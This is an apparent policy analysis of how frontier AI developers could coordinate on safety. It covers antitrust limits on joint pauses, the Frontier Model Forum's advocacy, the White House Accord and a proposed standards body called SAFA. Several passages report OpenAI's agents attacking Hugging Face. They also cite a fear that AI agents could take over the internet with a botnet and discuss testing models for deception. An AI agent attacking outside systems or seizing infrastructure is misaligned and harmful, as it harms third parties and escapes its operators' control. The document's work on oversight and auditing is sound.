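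A member may even benefit from reporting the others. Daimler told the European Commission about the carmakers' agreement on exhaust cleaning and escaped a fine of about €727 million. Developers that agreed openly on a delay would have no secret to reveal, but a member under investigation could still gain by being the first to cooperate with the authorities.

Developers still have two lawful responses when a rival cheats. Each can decide by itself to stop complying, which is the punishment in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. This deters cheating but reduces safety, because more developers then skip the test. An independent auditor could also publish accurate results and let customers decide separately what to buy. This is much safer legally than a boycott, but it works only if customers care about the results.

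### Existing protections and their gaps

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to sue over a planned joint activity. In 2000, the department told the Electric Power Research Institute that it had no plans to challenge energy companies' exchange of information about cyber threats. A letter reflects only the department's present intentions and doesn't stop a private lawsuit. The department can also decline to answer, which Felstead suggests may explain why developers hadn't asked for a letter.

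The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives stronger protection. Courts must judge joint research under the rule of reason, and partners that notify the government owe only actual damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Congress extended these benefits to standards bodies in 2004. Congress had reason to think these bodies needed protection, because in 1982 the Supreme Court had held the American Society of Mechanical Engineers liable after volunteers misused its boiler-safety code against a competitor.

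The 2004 amendment protects the standards body but not the companies that take part. To be protected, the body must also have open procedures, a balance of interests and an appeals process. The protection covers writing a voluntary standard and checking products against it, but not a joint refusal to deal. The Act's definition of joint research excludes agreements that restrict how members market or distribute their products, so Felstead doubts that it covers a development pause. The Act therefore gives the most protection to activities that already carried fairly little legal risk.

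The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and exempts certain exchanges from competition law. The exemption covers companies that share signs of a cyber threat or defensive measures, or help each other respond to an attack. Details of a jailbreak used for hacking might qualify, but a test result about biological weapons probably wouldn't. Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2025 and revived it that November. A later extension ran to 30 September 2026, and it is uncertain whether the exemption has been in force since. A 2014 policy statement by the Justice Department and the FTC still offers some reassurance, though it doesn't bind courts.

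Felstead also mentions section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence and gives participants a defence in competition cases. The government used it in 2020 to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. It might let AI developers agree to a joint delay without a new statute, but only if the government sponsored and supervised the agreement.

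The White House Accord on Super Intelligence lacks that legal basis. Its provision for regular meetings might help signatories show that they met openly and for a legitimate purpose, but a voluntary accord can't suspend an act of Congress. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their efforts to support petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that official approval gave no immunity unless the companies had obtained it in the way Congress required.

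On 3 December 2026, the Justice Department cited the Accord in a memo on companies' use of AI, when describing the internal controls companies should have (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ issues guidance on corporate use of AI*). Those controls concern how a company runs itself, so the citation doesn't give signatories permission to make agreements with rivals.

### Proposals for a clearer law

Felstead's 2025 proposals would widen some of these protections. They include having Congress amend the research Act to cover safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review, each with a specific trigger such as a newly discovered capability. A court would still weigh the pause under the rule of reason, so a member could lose, but it would have a chance to explain the danger that led to the pause.

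The Law Reform Institute has drafted a full exemption modelled on the cybersecurity law. It would cover "information or assistance relating to a frontier model risk" when companies provide it to prevent, investigate or reduce that risk. Government agencies could still ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct. The draft would clearly protect a warning about a dangerous capability, but two companies that both keep their models off the market may not be giving each other "assistance".

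Agencies could act faster than Congress. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and Felstead wants new ones with a safe harbour for AI safety research. Under the old guidelines, the agencies generally didn't challenge collaborations between companies with a combined market share of 20% or less. That threshold would be little use to the largest developers, but new guidelines could define the safe harbour by the type of work instead.

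Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies in the annual defence bill earlier that year. The exemption had not become law by then, and it is unclear what happened to it afterwards.

### The argument over a waiver

On 12 September 2026, Amodei wrote that the government would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

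Three days later, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption from competition law. He thought they were asking for barriers to entry that would protect them from challengers, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson presented this as his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports that in August he had called competition between model developers "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases as a healthy sign. A joint slowdown would make those releases less frequent.

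OpenAI did not think the companies needed a waiver to discuss safety. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said OpenAI had already been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks. This position was also convenient for OpenAI, since admitting that it needed a waiver would have cast doubt on the legality of those talks.

Stanley Woodward, who leads the Justice Department's competition work, offered to meet any developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. The department was considering whether to update the 2014 cybersecurity statement for AI. By 7 October, AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*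 (Koenig, 2026).

Critics outside the government also thought existing law was sufficient. According to Mondaq, Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said competition law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety work. Miller similarly argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Hanley and Rao (2026) go further in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* and call the industry's request a ruse.

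The two sides are partly discussing different acts. OpenAI and Kanter are probably right that developers can exchange technical warnings without an exemption, but that doesn't make a joint delay lawful. Amodei's essay called for a slower pace as well as safety talks, and a waiver limited to "conversations" would not necessarily protect an agreement that came out of them. An exemption broad enough to cover a delay would be more useful for safety, but it would also give Ferguson more reason to be suspicious.

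Federal officials have also been watching the developers. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Justice Department's acting antitrust chief, Omeed Assefi, declined to comment on the cooperation against Chinese copying but said his division monitored such matters. On 30 September, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that there was a separate industry-wide inquiry. Axios describes it as an AI safety inquiry that began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, so Amodei's later request can't have prompted it. The inquiry is not evidence that the FTC suspects an illegal agreement.

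### The lawsuit over an alleged slowdown

On 18 September 2026, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) and Google in the federal court for the Northern District of California. They want to represent paying subscribers across the country. They allege that the four developers illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this made subscriptions less valuable.

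The plaintiffs' main evidence is public. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and the heads of the other three companies' AI work endorsed it the same day. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The plaintiffs don't object to a company deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026), and they accept that developers may ask the government for regulation (Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

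The plaintiffs first have to show that the developers made an agreement. Praising a rival's essay is weaker evidence of one than promising to delay a particular model, and Google's release of its new model Argon within weeks suggests it hadn't agreed to wait. But an agreement doesn't have to be secret or detailed, and records of the companies' private safety talks could strengthen the case.

If the plaintiffs prove an agreement, the court could treat it as an ordinary limit on output, which would leave the developers no chance to justify it. Felstead notes that judges sometimes avoid this approach when they have little experience with a type of arrangement. But even under the rule of reason, the engineers' case would prevent the developers from defending a slowdown by arguing that competition is dangerous.

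The subscribers must also show that the agreement harmed them. In another 2026 case, a judge dismissed consumers' claims that Google's search agreements had held back innovation, because the consumers had no evidence that better search engines would otherwise have been available. The AI subscribers face a similar difficulty, since they would have to show that without the agreement they would have received a better model, or received it sooner.

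Legal 500's account of 8 November mentions no ruling in the case, which was probably still at an early stage in early December. By then OpenAI and Anthropic had announced pauses, which the plaintiffs may cite as proof that the companies carried out a joint plan. OpenAI can point to its own agents' attack on Hugging Face as an independent reason to slow down. Anthropic may find it harder to show such a reason, because Amodei said no security incident had prompted its delay.

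## Does speaking to government for its members hold a body together?

American competition law allows rivals to lobby the government together for a law, even one that would slow them all down. A self-regulatory body can therefore speak to the government for its members at little legal risk. But speaking for them gives a company a reason to stay only if the company would lose something by leaving.

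### What members get that outsiders don't

A law that helps an industry helps every company in it, including those that paid nothing towards the lobbying. Olson argues that large associations survive anyway by attracting members with benefits they can withhold from outsiders, and lobbying with part of the income. The American Medical Association, for example, offered doctors a journal and help with malpractice suits.

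Olson thought many business associations could manage without members-only benefits because they were small. Suppose a law is worth $600 million to an industry, and spending $3 million on lobbying raises the chance of getting it by 6 percentage points. If six equal companies share the cost, each pays $500,000 and adds one percentage point to its chance of gaining $100 million, which is worth $1 million. Each does better by paying, even if outsiders benefit for free. If 600 equal companies share the cost, each pays $5,000 but its contribution is worth only $100 to it, so the association would have to offer each company $4,900 in members-only benefits to make up the difference.

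The Frontier Model Forum (FMF) has six members and had revenue of $3 million in 2025, so it could in principle cover its costs like the six companies in the example, but only if all its members wanted the same law.

A body can withhold access to officials from non-members more easily than it can withhold the benefits of a law. A company that meets officials regularly learns early what they are considering and can point out mistakes in a draft. However, the FMF's members already have plenty of access of their own. When the forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified to Congress in June 2026, Google had its own witness at the same hearing, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *AI, Cybersecurity Leaders Stress the Need for US Leadership* (2026). *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter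 of 2026. That is almost twice the FMF's revenue for a year.

A shared voice would be worth more to companies that find it harder to get officials' attention. *Corporate America demands a stronger voice on AI* (Mills, 2026) reports that even JPMorgan, GM and Pfizer want a bigger say in AI policy. A small developer would probably value representation much more than Google does, but none of the FMF's members are small developers.

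The FMF can still offer its members some credibility. An official may suspect that Google's advice is meant to help Google, but advice that five of its rivals also accept is harder to dismiss.

### What six companies can say together

If every member can block a statement, the body can ask only for something that all of them like at least as much as what they expect to happen without it. Suppose we rate laws from 0 (no law) to 10 (very strict), and six members' ideal laws are rated 1, 3, 4, 4, 6 and 7. Each member prefers laws closer to its ideal.

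| Law the members expect | Laws that all six would accept instead |
|---|---|
| 0 | Anything up to 2 |
| 4 | None |
| 8 | Anything from 6 to 8 |
| 10 | Anything from 4 to 10 |

When members expect no law, the most reluctant one limits how strict a law the body can support. It would accept a strictness of up to 2, which is as far from its ideal as having no law. When they expect a 4, the most reluctant member would block anything stricter and the keenest would block anything milder, so the body takes no position. When they expect an 8, the body can take a position again, because every member would prefer a milder law. A majority vote would settle on 4 in every case, but the members on the losing side might leave.

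*American Business and Public Policy* (Bauer, Pool and Dexter, 1963), a study of lobbying over American tariffs, found that broad business associations often avoided taking a clear position because their members disagreed. The US Chamber of Commerce also generally avoids issues that divide business, so Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* (2000) uses the Chamber's positions to identify issues on which business is united.

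An association that takes a public position when its members are divided can lose some of them. In 2009, the US Chamber of Commerce campaigned against climate legislation that some of its members supported, and Apple and the energy companies Exelon and PG&E left.

### What the Frontier Model Forum asks for

The FMF's comments to the US government are mostly about how to test AI models and manage their risks. In September 2024, it responded to draft guidance on misuse from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and said its comments rested on "areas of consensus" and insight from its own work (Frontier Model Forum, 2024). It was more tentative in a separate comment on chemical and biological risks, which offered "initial viewpoints" (Frontier Model Forum, 2024).

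One of the FMF's main requests was for NIST to explicitly endorse "marginal risk", which means judging a model by how much danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools, such as a search engine. It accepted that absolute risk may be a better measure for some social harms, such as bias. It also warned that publishing too much about safety tests could help criminals, and suggested keeping some test questions secret.

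Both requests have good technical reasons, and both suit developers. If six similar models are available, each company can argue that its own adds little to the danger from the other five, even if the six together have made an attack much easier. NIST's next draft, in January 2025, put more emphasis on marginal risk, but many others had also commented, so the FMF may not have caused the change.

Other comments are similar. In September 2025, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked NIST for separate testing guidance for advanced general-purpose AI, consistent with existing international standards. It is hard to list everything a general-purpose model might do, whereas a model that only looks for pneumonia in X-rays has a known task and known ways to fail. In March 2026, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) asked for research on "prompt injection", in which someone hides instructions in material that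 an AI agent reads, and on how to control which tools an agent can use.

None of the comments on misuse, testing or agents proposes licences, compulsory tests, penalties or a delay before release. This is weak evidence of disagreement, because NIST had asked about voluntary guidance. In early 2025 the White House made a much broader request, for ideas for its AI Action Plan. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response* (2025) supports research on measurement, international standards and "voluntary pre- and post-deployment evaluations by government experts", and again proposes no binding rule. The FMF did not ask for federal protection from state AI laws, as OpenAI did in its own response, or for tighter export controls on chips, as Anthropic did.

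### A forum that doesn't lobby

In *Microsoft, Google, and OpenAI just became charter members*, Confino (2023) described the new Frontier Model Forum as possibly "the first true A.I. lobby". The Forum says it does not lobby, although its tax status would allow it to.

The FMF can keep to this policy and still comment on government plans, since federal law generally doesn't count public testimony to Congress or replies to an agency's public request for comments as lobbying. In *The AI Security Landscape*, Meserole (2026) told the subcommittee that he would "refrain from advocating or lobbying for specific policy measures". He then recommended clearer guidance on competition law and export controls, and said policymakers should strengthen existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones. The FMF runs one of those channels, so it has an interest in that advice.

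The no-lobbying policy can't fully explain the FMF's silence on binding rules, because Meserole was willing to recommend changes in government practice. Clearer competition law would help every member and probably offend none, while a licensing law would divide them. The FMF seems to speak when its members agree, although the policy also gives it a convenient reason to avoid subjects on which they disagree.

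### Disagreements that the forum would have to bridge

In 2024, California's SB 1047 would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, be able to shut the models down and hire outside auditors. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, and after legislators made many of them, Amodei wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk of xAI, which was not a member, supported the bill, which put him closer to Anthropic's position than three of Anthropic's fellow members were. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

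The disagreement was narrower in 2025 over SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by meeting federal or European terms. After he signed it, Meta called the law a positive step. The law required much less than SB 1047, and FMF members had already promised to publish frameworks. The FMF doesn't appear to have taken a public position on either bill.

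By July 2026, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had each published a plan for regulation. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* compares the plans. All three leaders wanted independent tests of frontier models before release and wanted the United States to lead, but they disagreed about who should have final authority.

| Proposal | Existing body it resembles | Who would be in charge | How it would gain force |
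|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency | Power to block a release from the first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA | An industry-funded body under federal oversight | Voluntary reviews that could become a condition of selling models |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites | A US-led international forum | Certification, with access to models and markets as the reward |

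A joint statement could ask for independent testing but would have to leave out who could stop a release. Developers might still agree on more than that, because people sometimes support a plan weaker than the one they want. Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, called Hassabis's plan "excellent", although Amodei wanted a federal agency with stronger powers. Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also praised Hassabis's plan.

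Meta's Mark Zuckerberg is probably harder to persuade, given his opposition to industry-wide coordination. Yet Stan (2026) reports in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* that he proposed the White House Accord to President Trump at a state dinner and then drafted it. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the document has no penalties and names no agency to supervise companies. It commits them to internal controls, outside auditors, oversight by board members and regular meetings about standards. The example predicts roughly this when companies expect no law, because the most reluctant company limits what they can all promise. But Microsoft and Amazon attended the event and didn't sign even this accord, so strictness can't be the only thing that divides members.

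Individuals have the same difficulty. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 statement on slowing development, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace of automated AI research. It didn't call for a pause. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* quotes signatories who disagree about what should follow. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but prefers a planned approach to a panic. John Schulman of the developer Thinking Machines would like companies to design the system voluntarily before the government steps in.

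In November, *How AI Companies Want to Be Governed* (Pielemeier, Kakkar and colleagues, 2026) compared the positions of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and summed them up as "a variety of proposals without clear rules".

### Technical help or a way to delay rules?

On the favourable view, the FMF gives officials technical knowledge they lack. Meserole told Congress that recent advances in AI shouldn't have surprised anyone. In early 2025, researchers predicted that the best score on a software engineering test would rise from about 60% to 87% within roughly a year. The leading models scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic reported 93% for its more advanced Mythos model. An official who knew of the forecast could have prepared earlier. But it was already public, so the FMF would add more by passing on what only its members know.

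Critics argue that a private body makes binding rules seem less urgent. According to 李, a person who had worked with the FMF doubted that new bodies necessarily solve the problem, and said companies and policymakers sometimes set them up in response to public concern about risks.

Both views could be right. Bauer, Pool and Dexter found that lobbyists often acted as assistants to legislators who already agreed with them, supplying facts and drafting speeches. Accurate technical help can therefore strengthen one side of a political argument. The FMF called the science of AI safety "relatively immature" in 2024 and "still nascent" in 2025, and in 2026 it called the security of AI agents "still nascent". These descriptions are reasonable, but they also support waiting to regulate. It would be easier to tell technical advice from an attempt to delay regulation if the FMF stated what test results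 would show that the science is mature enough for a binding rule.

The FMF's response to a specific bill would be even better evidence. Suppose a government proposed to make one of the FMF's recommended tests compulsory. A body that mainly wanted to inform officials would explain where the test works and where it doesn't, even if some members had failed it, while one that mainly wanted delay would tell legislators the test was too unreliable to require but still recommend it to companies. Records of the FMF's private briefings would also help, particularly if they showed whether it had ever given officials information that embarrassed a member.

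SB 53 is some evidence against the critical view. The California law turned a voluntary practice, publishing safety frameworks, into a legal duty. The FMF's work on those frameworks may have made the law easier to write and to accept. But the law's requirements were mild, and the voluntary frameworks may have helped keep them mild.

### When the threat of regulation recedes

Companies offer to do more voluntarily when they fear a law, but a body that exists mainly to influence that law can lose its purpose when the fear passes. American oil, coal and car companies were among the businesses that formed the Global Climate Coalition in 1989 to oppose compulsory limits on greenhouse gases. BP, Shell and Ford left in the late 1990s as their own positions changed. In 2001, President George W. Bush rejected the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty that would have imposed such limits. The coalition closed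 the next year, saying it had served its purpose.

Another group, the United States Climate Action Partnership, brought companies and environmental organisations together in 2007 to support a national limit on emissions. BP, ConocoPhillips and Caterpillar left in February 2010, when the legislation was in trouble in the Senate. Members of the two groups wanted opposite results, but both groups had little else to offer them once a law looked unlikely.

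The FMF has already faced a weaker version of this. In January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's order on AI safety, which had required developers to report some test results to the government. All six FMF members still signed the information-sharing agreement two months later. Work on it had begun well before then, and the companies faced new duties in Europe, so this doesn't prove that they would cooperate without any threat. But it suggests that they value one another's warnings for their own sake. A company that left would lose those warnings, but it could keep its lobbyists and would still benefit from any law its rivals obtained.

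Federal pressure had returned by the end of 2026, but officials dealt with the companies directly. On 3 December, members of the administration's AI task force met the Accord's signatories, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The FMF wasn't on the White House's list of participants.

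## Would the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI be stable?

The Accord's signatories are due to hire outside auditors a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that those auditors would presumably check. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want their planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) to decide who is qualified to do such audits. SAFA could probably last as a body that certifies auditors and writes rules for reporting incidents. It looks much less able to make members delay valuable models, because the plan has lost the government support that the first version relied on.

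### Hassabis wanted a federal body

Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed the first version on 14 July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He called for an American standards body like FINRA, overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. He thought it would need a large budget to attract the best experts and pay for the computing that large-scale tests require.

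The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Hassabis said in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* that most members should be independent, including winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

The plan has three steps:

1. The body sets capability thresholds. Any model that reaches them counts as "frontier-class", whatever country it comes from and whether or not its weights are open. Weaker models, such as those from start-ups and universities, are exempt.
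2. Developers voluntarily share frontier-class models "up to 30 days before release". The body tests them for dangers such as hacking ability, help with biological weapons and signs of deception.
3. Once the tests prove "effective and robust", a model has to pass them before its developer can deploy it in the United States.

Developers would help write the first tests. Later the Authority would write its own and keep them secret from developers, so that nobody could train a model to pass them. If the danger became serious enough, the Authority could also coordinate a slowdown.

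Kahn describes the test period as at least 30 days, but under Hassabis's wording 30 days is the maximum. A developer could therefore comply by handing over its model two days before release, which would leave very little time to look for a danger that nobody has seen before.

The order President Trump signed in June 2026 for officials to review powerful models before release also allowed 30 days. An earlier draft had allowed 90, according to PPC Land's *trump signs ai order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A consultant quoted there says Trump put off signing that draft after objections from industry figures, including David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Kahn reports that Sacks later saw merit in Hassabis's plan and preferred it to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

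Developers had a commercial reason to want a predictable test. Hassabis told Axios that the government's sudden order against Anthropic's models in June was "a bit of a wake-up call". Anthropic spent two and a half weeks negotiating their return without an established procedure. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, agreed to offer GPT-5.6 initially only to partners the government had vetted. A developer that could pass a recognised test in a known number of days could plan a launch much more easily.

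### The order that stalled

Hassabis had spent months briefing officials and rival developers and said the administration's reaction was very positive. He hoped the body would be working before the end of the year. Three days after his essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop.

Two accounts, both based on The Information's unnamed sources, differ on why the White House's draft order for a joint public-private regulator stalled. 李 attributes this to public opposition from the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, while Stan reports that the draft did not win enough support inside the administration.

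Both accounts may be true, since the two executives' opposition could have turned officials against the order. If the executives were the main obstacle, the government might return to the idea once they accepted some form of it. But if officials themselves didn't want a new regulator, the developers may have to wait for different officials.

### Amodei's essay and the joint work

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing a standards body before Amodei called for a slowdown in his 12 September essay, according to unnamed sources in The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The essay therefore can't be the origin of SAFA, but in it Amodei argued for cooperation much more urgently than Hassabis had.

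In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thought an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research.

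Amodei's plan had three steps. First, developers would give outside evaluators permanent access to their work, much like an employee's. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". He wrote that parts of this step would need government support. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

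Embedded evaluators would help a private agreement more than any other step. They would see a company's models during training, check whether the company was keeping its promises, and report incidents. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to the idea without waiting for its rivals, and Altman said OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

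Hassabis replied that the same concerns had led to his own proposal. The Straits Times reported that on 15 September OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on an idea that grew out of Hassabis's plan. This is the firmest public evidence for the project, because one of the companies said it openly.

### What SAFA would do

Nearly everything else about SAFA comes from people who spoke anonymously to The Information, whose report other outlets then summarised. Its functions, according to 李, would be to:

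- support outside tests of models before release;
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents;
- spell out what developers must do to keep the voluntary promises they have already made;
- certify auditors and auditing firms.

The third function could be useful because a shared interpretation of each promise would make it easier to tell a breach from a difference of opinion. When researchers scored companies on their promises to the White House, much of the disagreement between scorers came from vague wording.

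The working group had not decided which companies could join, or whether SAFA would test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing. Some members thought CAISI lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models and wanted to add tests, but the division of work between SAFA and CAISI was still undecided.

CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. Chris Fall resigned in July after about three months, Kahn reports, and the administration had already replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he used to work for Anthropic. A weak public tester gives companies a reason to pay for a private one. But if officials distrust anyone with links to Anthropic, they may also distrust test results from a body Anthropic helped found.

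The possible leaders reportedly include Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump, and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. The group also discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar, while 李 reports that they had not formally contacted some of the people on the list. A chief executive and a chair with friends in opposite parties might help SAFA survive a change of government.

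The two candidates for scientific adviser know frontier AI well but have interests of their own. Paul Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and advises CAISI. Beth Barnes runs METR, the research group that investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR is an obvious choice to evaluate developers, so Barnes would probably have to stay out of decisions about who qualifies as an evaluator.

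SAFA does not appear to have launched by 4 December 2026. One news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but none of the three companies seems to have confirmed it. In an October article, an Anthropic spokesperson said the company was discussing collaborations with industry groups, which would be an odd way to describe a body it had just founded. The founders had hoped to start at the end of 2026 or in early 2027, so they were not yet late.

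### The Accord covers more companies but asks less of them

While the three companies planned SAFA, they also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is only 308 words long, according to Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four commitments. Each company promises to:

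- monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment, and ensure that they don't break into other systems;
- give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems;
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the controls;
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of overseeing all this.

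The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to "establish standards and best practices to improve the safety of their systems". They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops, but set no date or condition for doing so.

The timetable announced on 3 December covers auditors and minimum standards. It also calls for each company, by 31 December 2026, to have an internal monitoring team and to announce a process for putting its controls into effect. By 31 January 2027, each "will aim to have" its board committee meet to review compliance, CNA reports. That wording would let a company miss the meeting without breaking a promise.

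| | The Accord | SAFA as reported |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Anthropic, Google, OpenAI at first |
| Who sets standards | The signatories, at their meetings | SAFA |
| Who chooses the auditor | Each company | Undecided, but SAFA would certify those who qualify |
| Penalties | None | Not yet known |
| Government's role | The president signed it, and officials follow its progress | None |

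Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord has no common auditor or testing method. A company could hire the most lenient auditor it can find, as some shipowners once did with their inspectors. SAFA could prevent this among its own members by refusing to certify lenient auditors. If the Accord's other signatories came to use SAFA's list of certified auditors, SAFA would influence Meta and xAI without either joining.

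The Accord could also make SAFA seem unnecessary. Zuckerberg called the Accord "a significant positive step", and any company that finds SAFA too strict can now claim to follow a standard that the president has signed. The founders might also prefer to settle standards at the Accord's meetings, where Meta and xAI would have to accept the same rules. That would bring in two more developers, but the rules would probably be weaker.

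### How the plan measures up

| Condition | What would help an agreement to last | SAFA as reported | Assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection lag | Members learn of a breach within months | Reporting rules and certified auditors; Anthropic and OpenAI also promise embedded evaluators | Promising |
| Penalties | A breach costs more than it gains | Not yet known | Weak |
| Outsiders | Enough capable developers take part | Three companies, with membership undecided | Weak |
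| Leadership | One member, or a few, gain enough to carry the cost | Three strong rivals, none clearly dominant | Fair |
| State backing | Legal powers, a believable threat or rewards | No government oversight | Weak |
| Legal room | Competition law allows the rules | Good for test standards, poor for joint delays | Mixed |

**Detection lag.** An annual audit would be too slow if members knew its date. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cheating paid once the lag reached three quarters, and a developer that skipped a test just after one audit would have a whole year before the next. Surprise audits work better because the developer can't choose a safe moment. Suppose that in each quarter there is a probability *h* of an audit that is certain to find the breach. With the same payoffs, complying pays if

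*h* ≥ (1 − *d*) / *d*.

When *d* is 0.776, *h* must be at least 29%, or slightly more than one surprise audit a year. An embedded evaluator could notice a skipped test within days. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reports that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by November. OpenAI said in October that it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

Checks on real developers may need to be faster than the example suggests. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, said the time between generations of models "is measured in weeks", according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times. A breach that stays hidden for six months could therefore help a developer build several more models.

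Tests before release would also miss models that developers use only internally. Outlook India reports that Elon Musk said research was unlikely to slow down, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. If a developer used an untested model to speed up work on the next one, it would gain the lasting lead that makes cheating hardest to deter. SAFA would need access to internal models to prevent this. Amodei's embedded evaluators would have that access, but it is unclear whether SAFA could see their findings.

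**Penalties.** Without legal powers, SAFA could punish a member only by withdrawing the benefits of membership. Hassabis told Axios that one of these, the frontier label, was a "pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have". But under his plan, any developer with a capable enough model would earn the label, even a careless one, so it would do little for safety unless SAFA could withdraw it for bad conduct.

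Amodei describes another private source of pressure. When people choose to work at Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that "almost without fail", those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If researchers cared whether an employer belonged to SAFA, an expelled developer could lose people it badly needs. But this is Amodei's own account of his company's influence, and it concerns practices that rivals could copy. Copying a long delay to an important model would be far more expensive.

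SAFA would have more power over auditors than over developers. An auditor that lost its certificate might lose every member as a customer, and the work can be valuable, as Anthropic's $1 billion contract with Accenture suggests. The threat of losing its certificate could offset some of the pressure on an auditor to please the developer paying for the audit. But the same developers would run SAFA, and they might not want to punish an auditor for being too lenient with them.

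In the example with six identical developers, a group needed at least three members to gain by acting together, and competition from outsiders could turn that gain into a loss. SAFA would start with three members, and as a private body it can't keep anyone out of the American market. Hassabis's version could have reached outsiders, including foreign ones, because every frontier-class model would eventually have had to pass before deployment in that market.

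**Leadership.** No founder is strong enough to support the others, but each is rich enough to pay a large share of the costs, so SAFA is vulnerable to a single departure. If the founders paid equal shares, a member unhappy with a test result could threaten to withdraw a third of the budget. It could also stop handing over its models.

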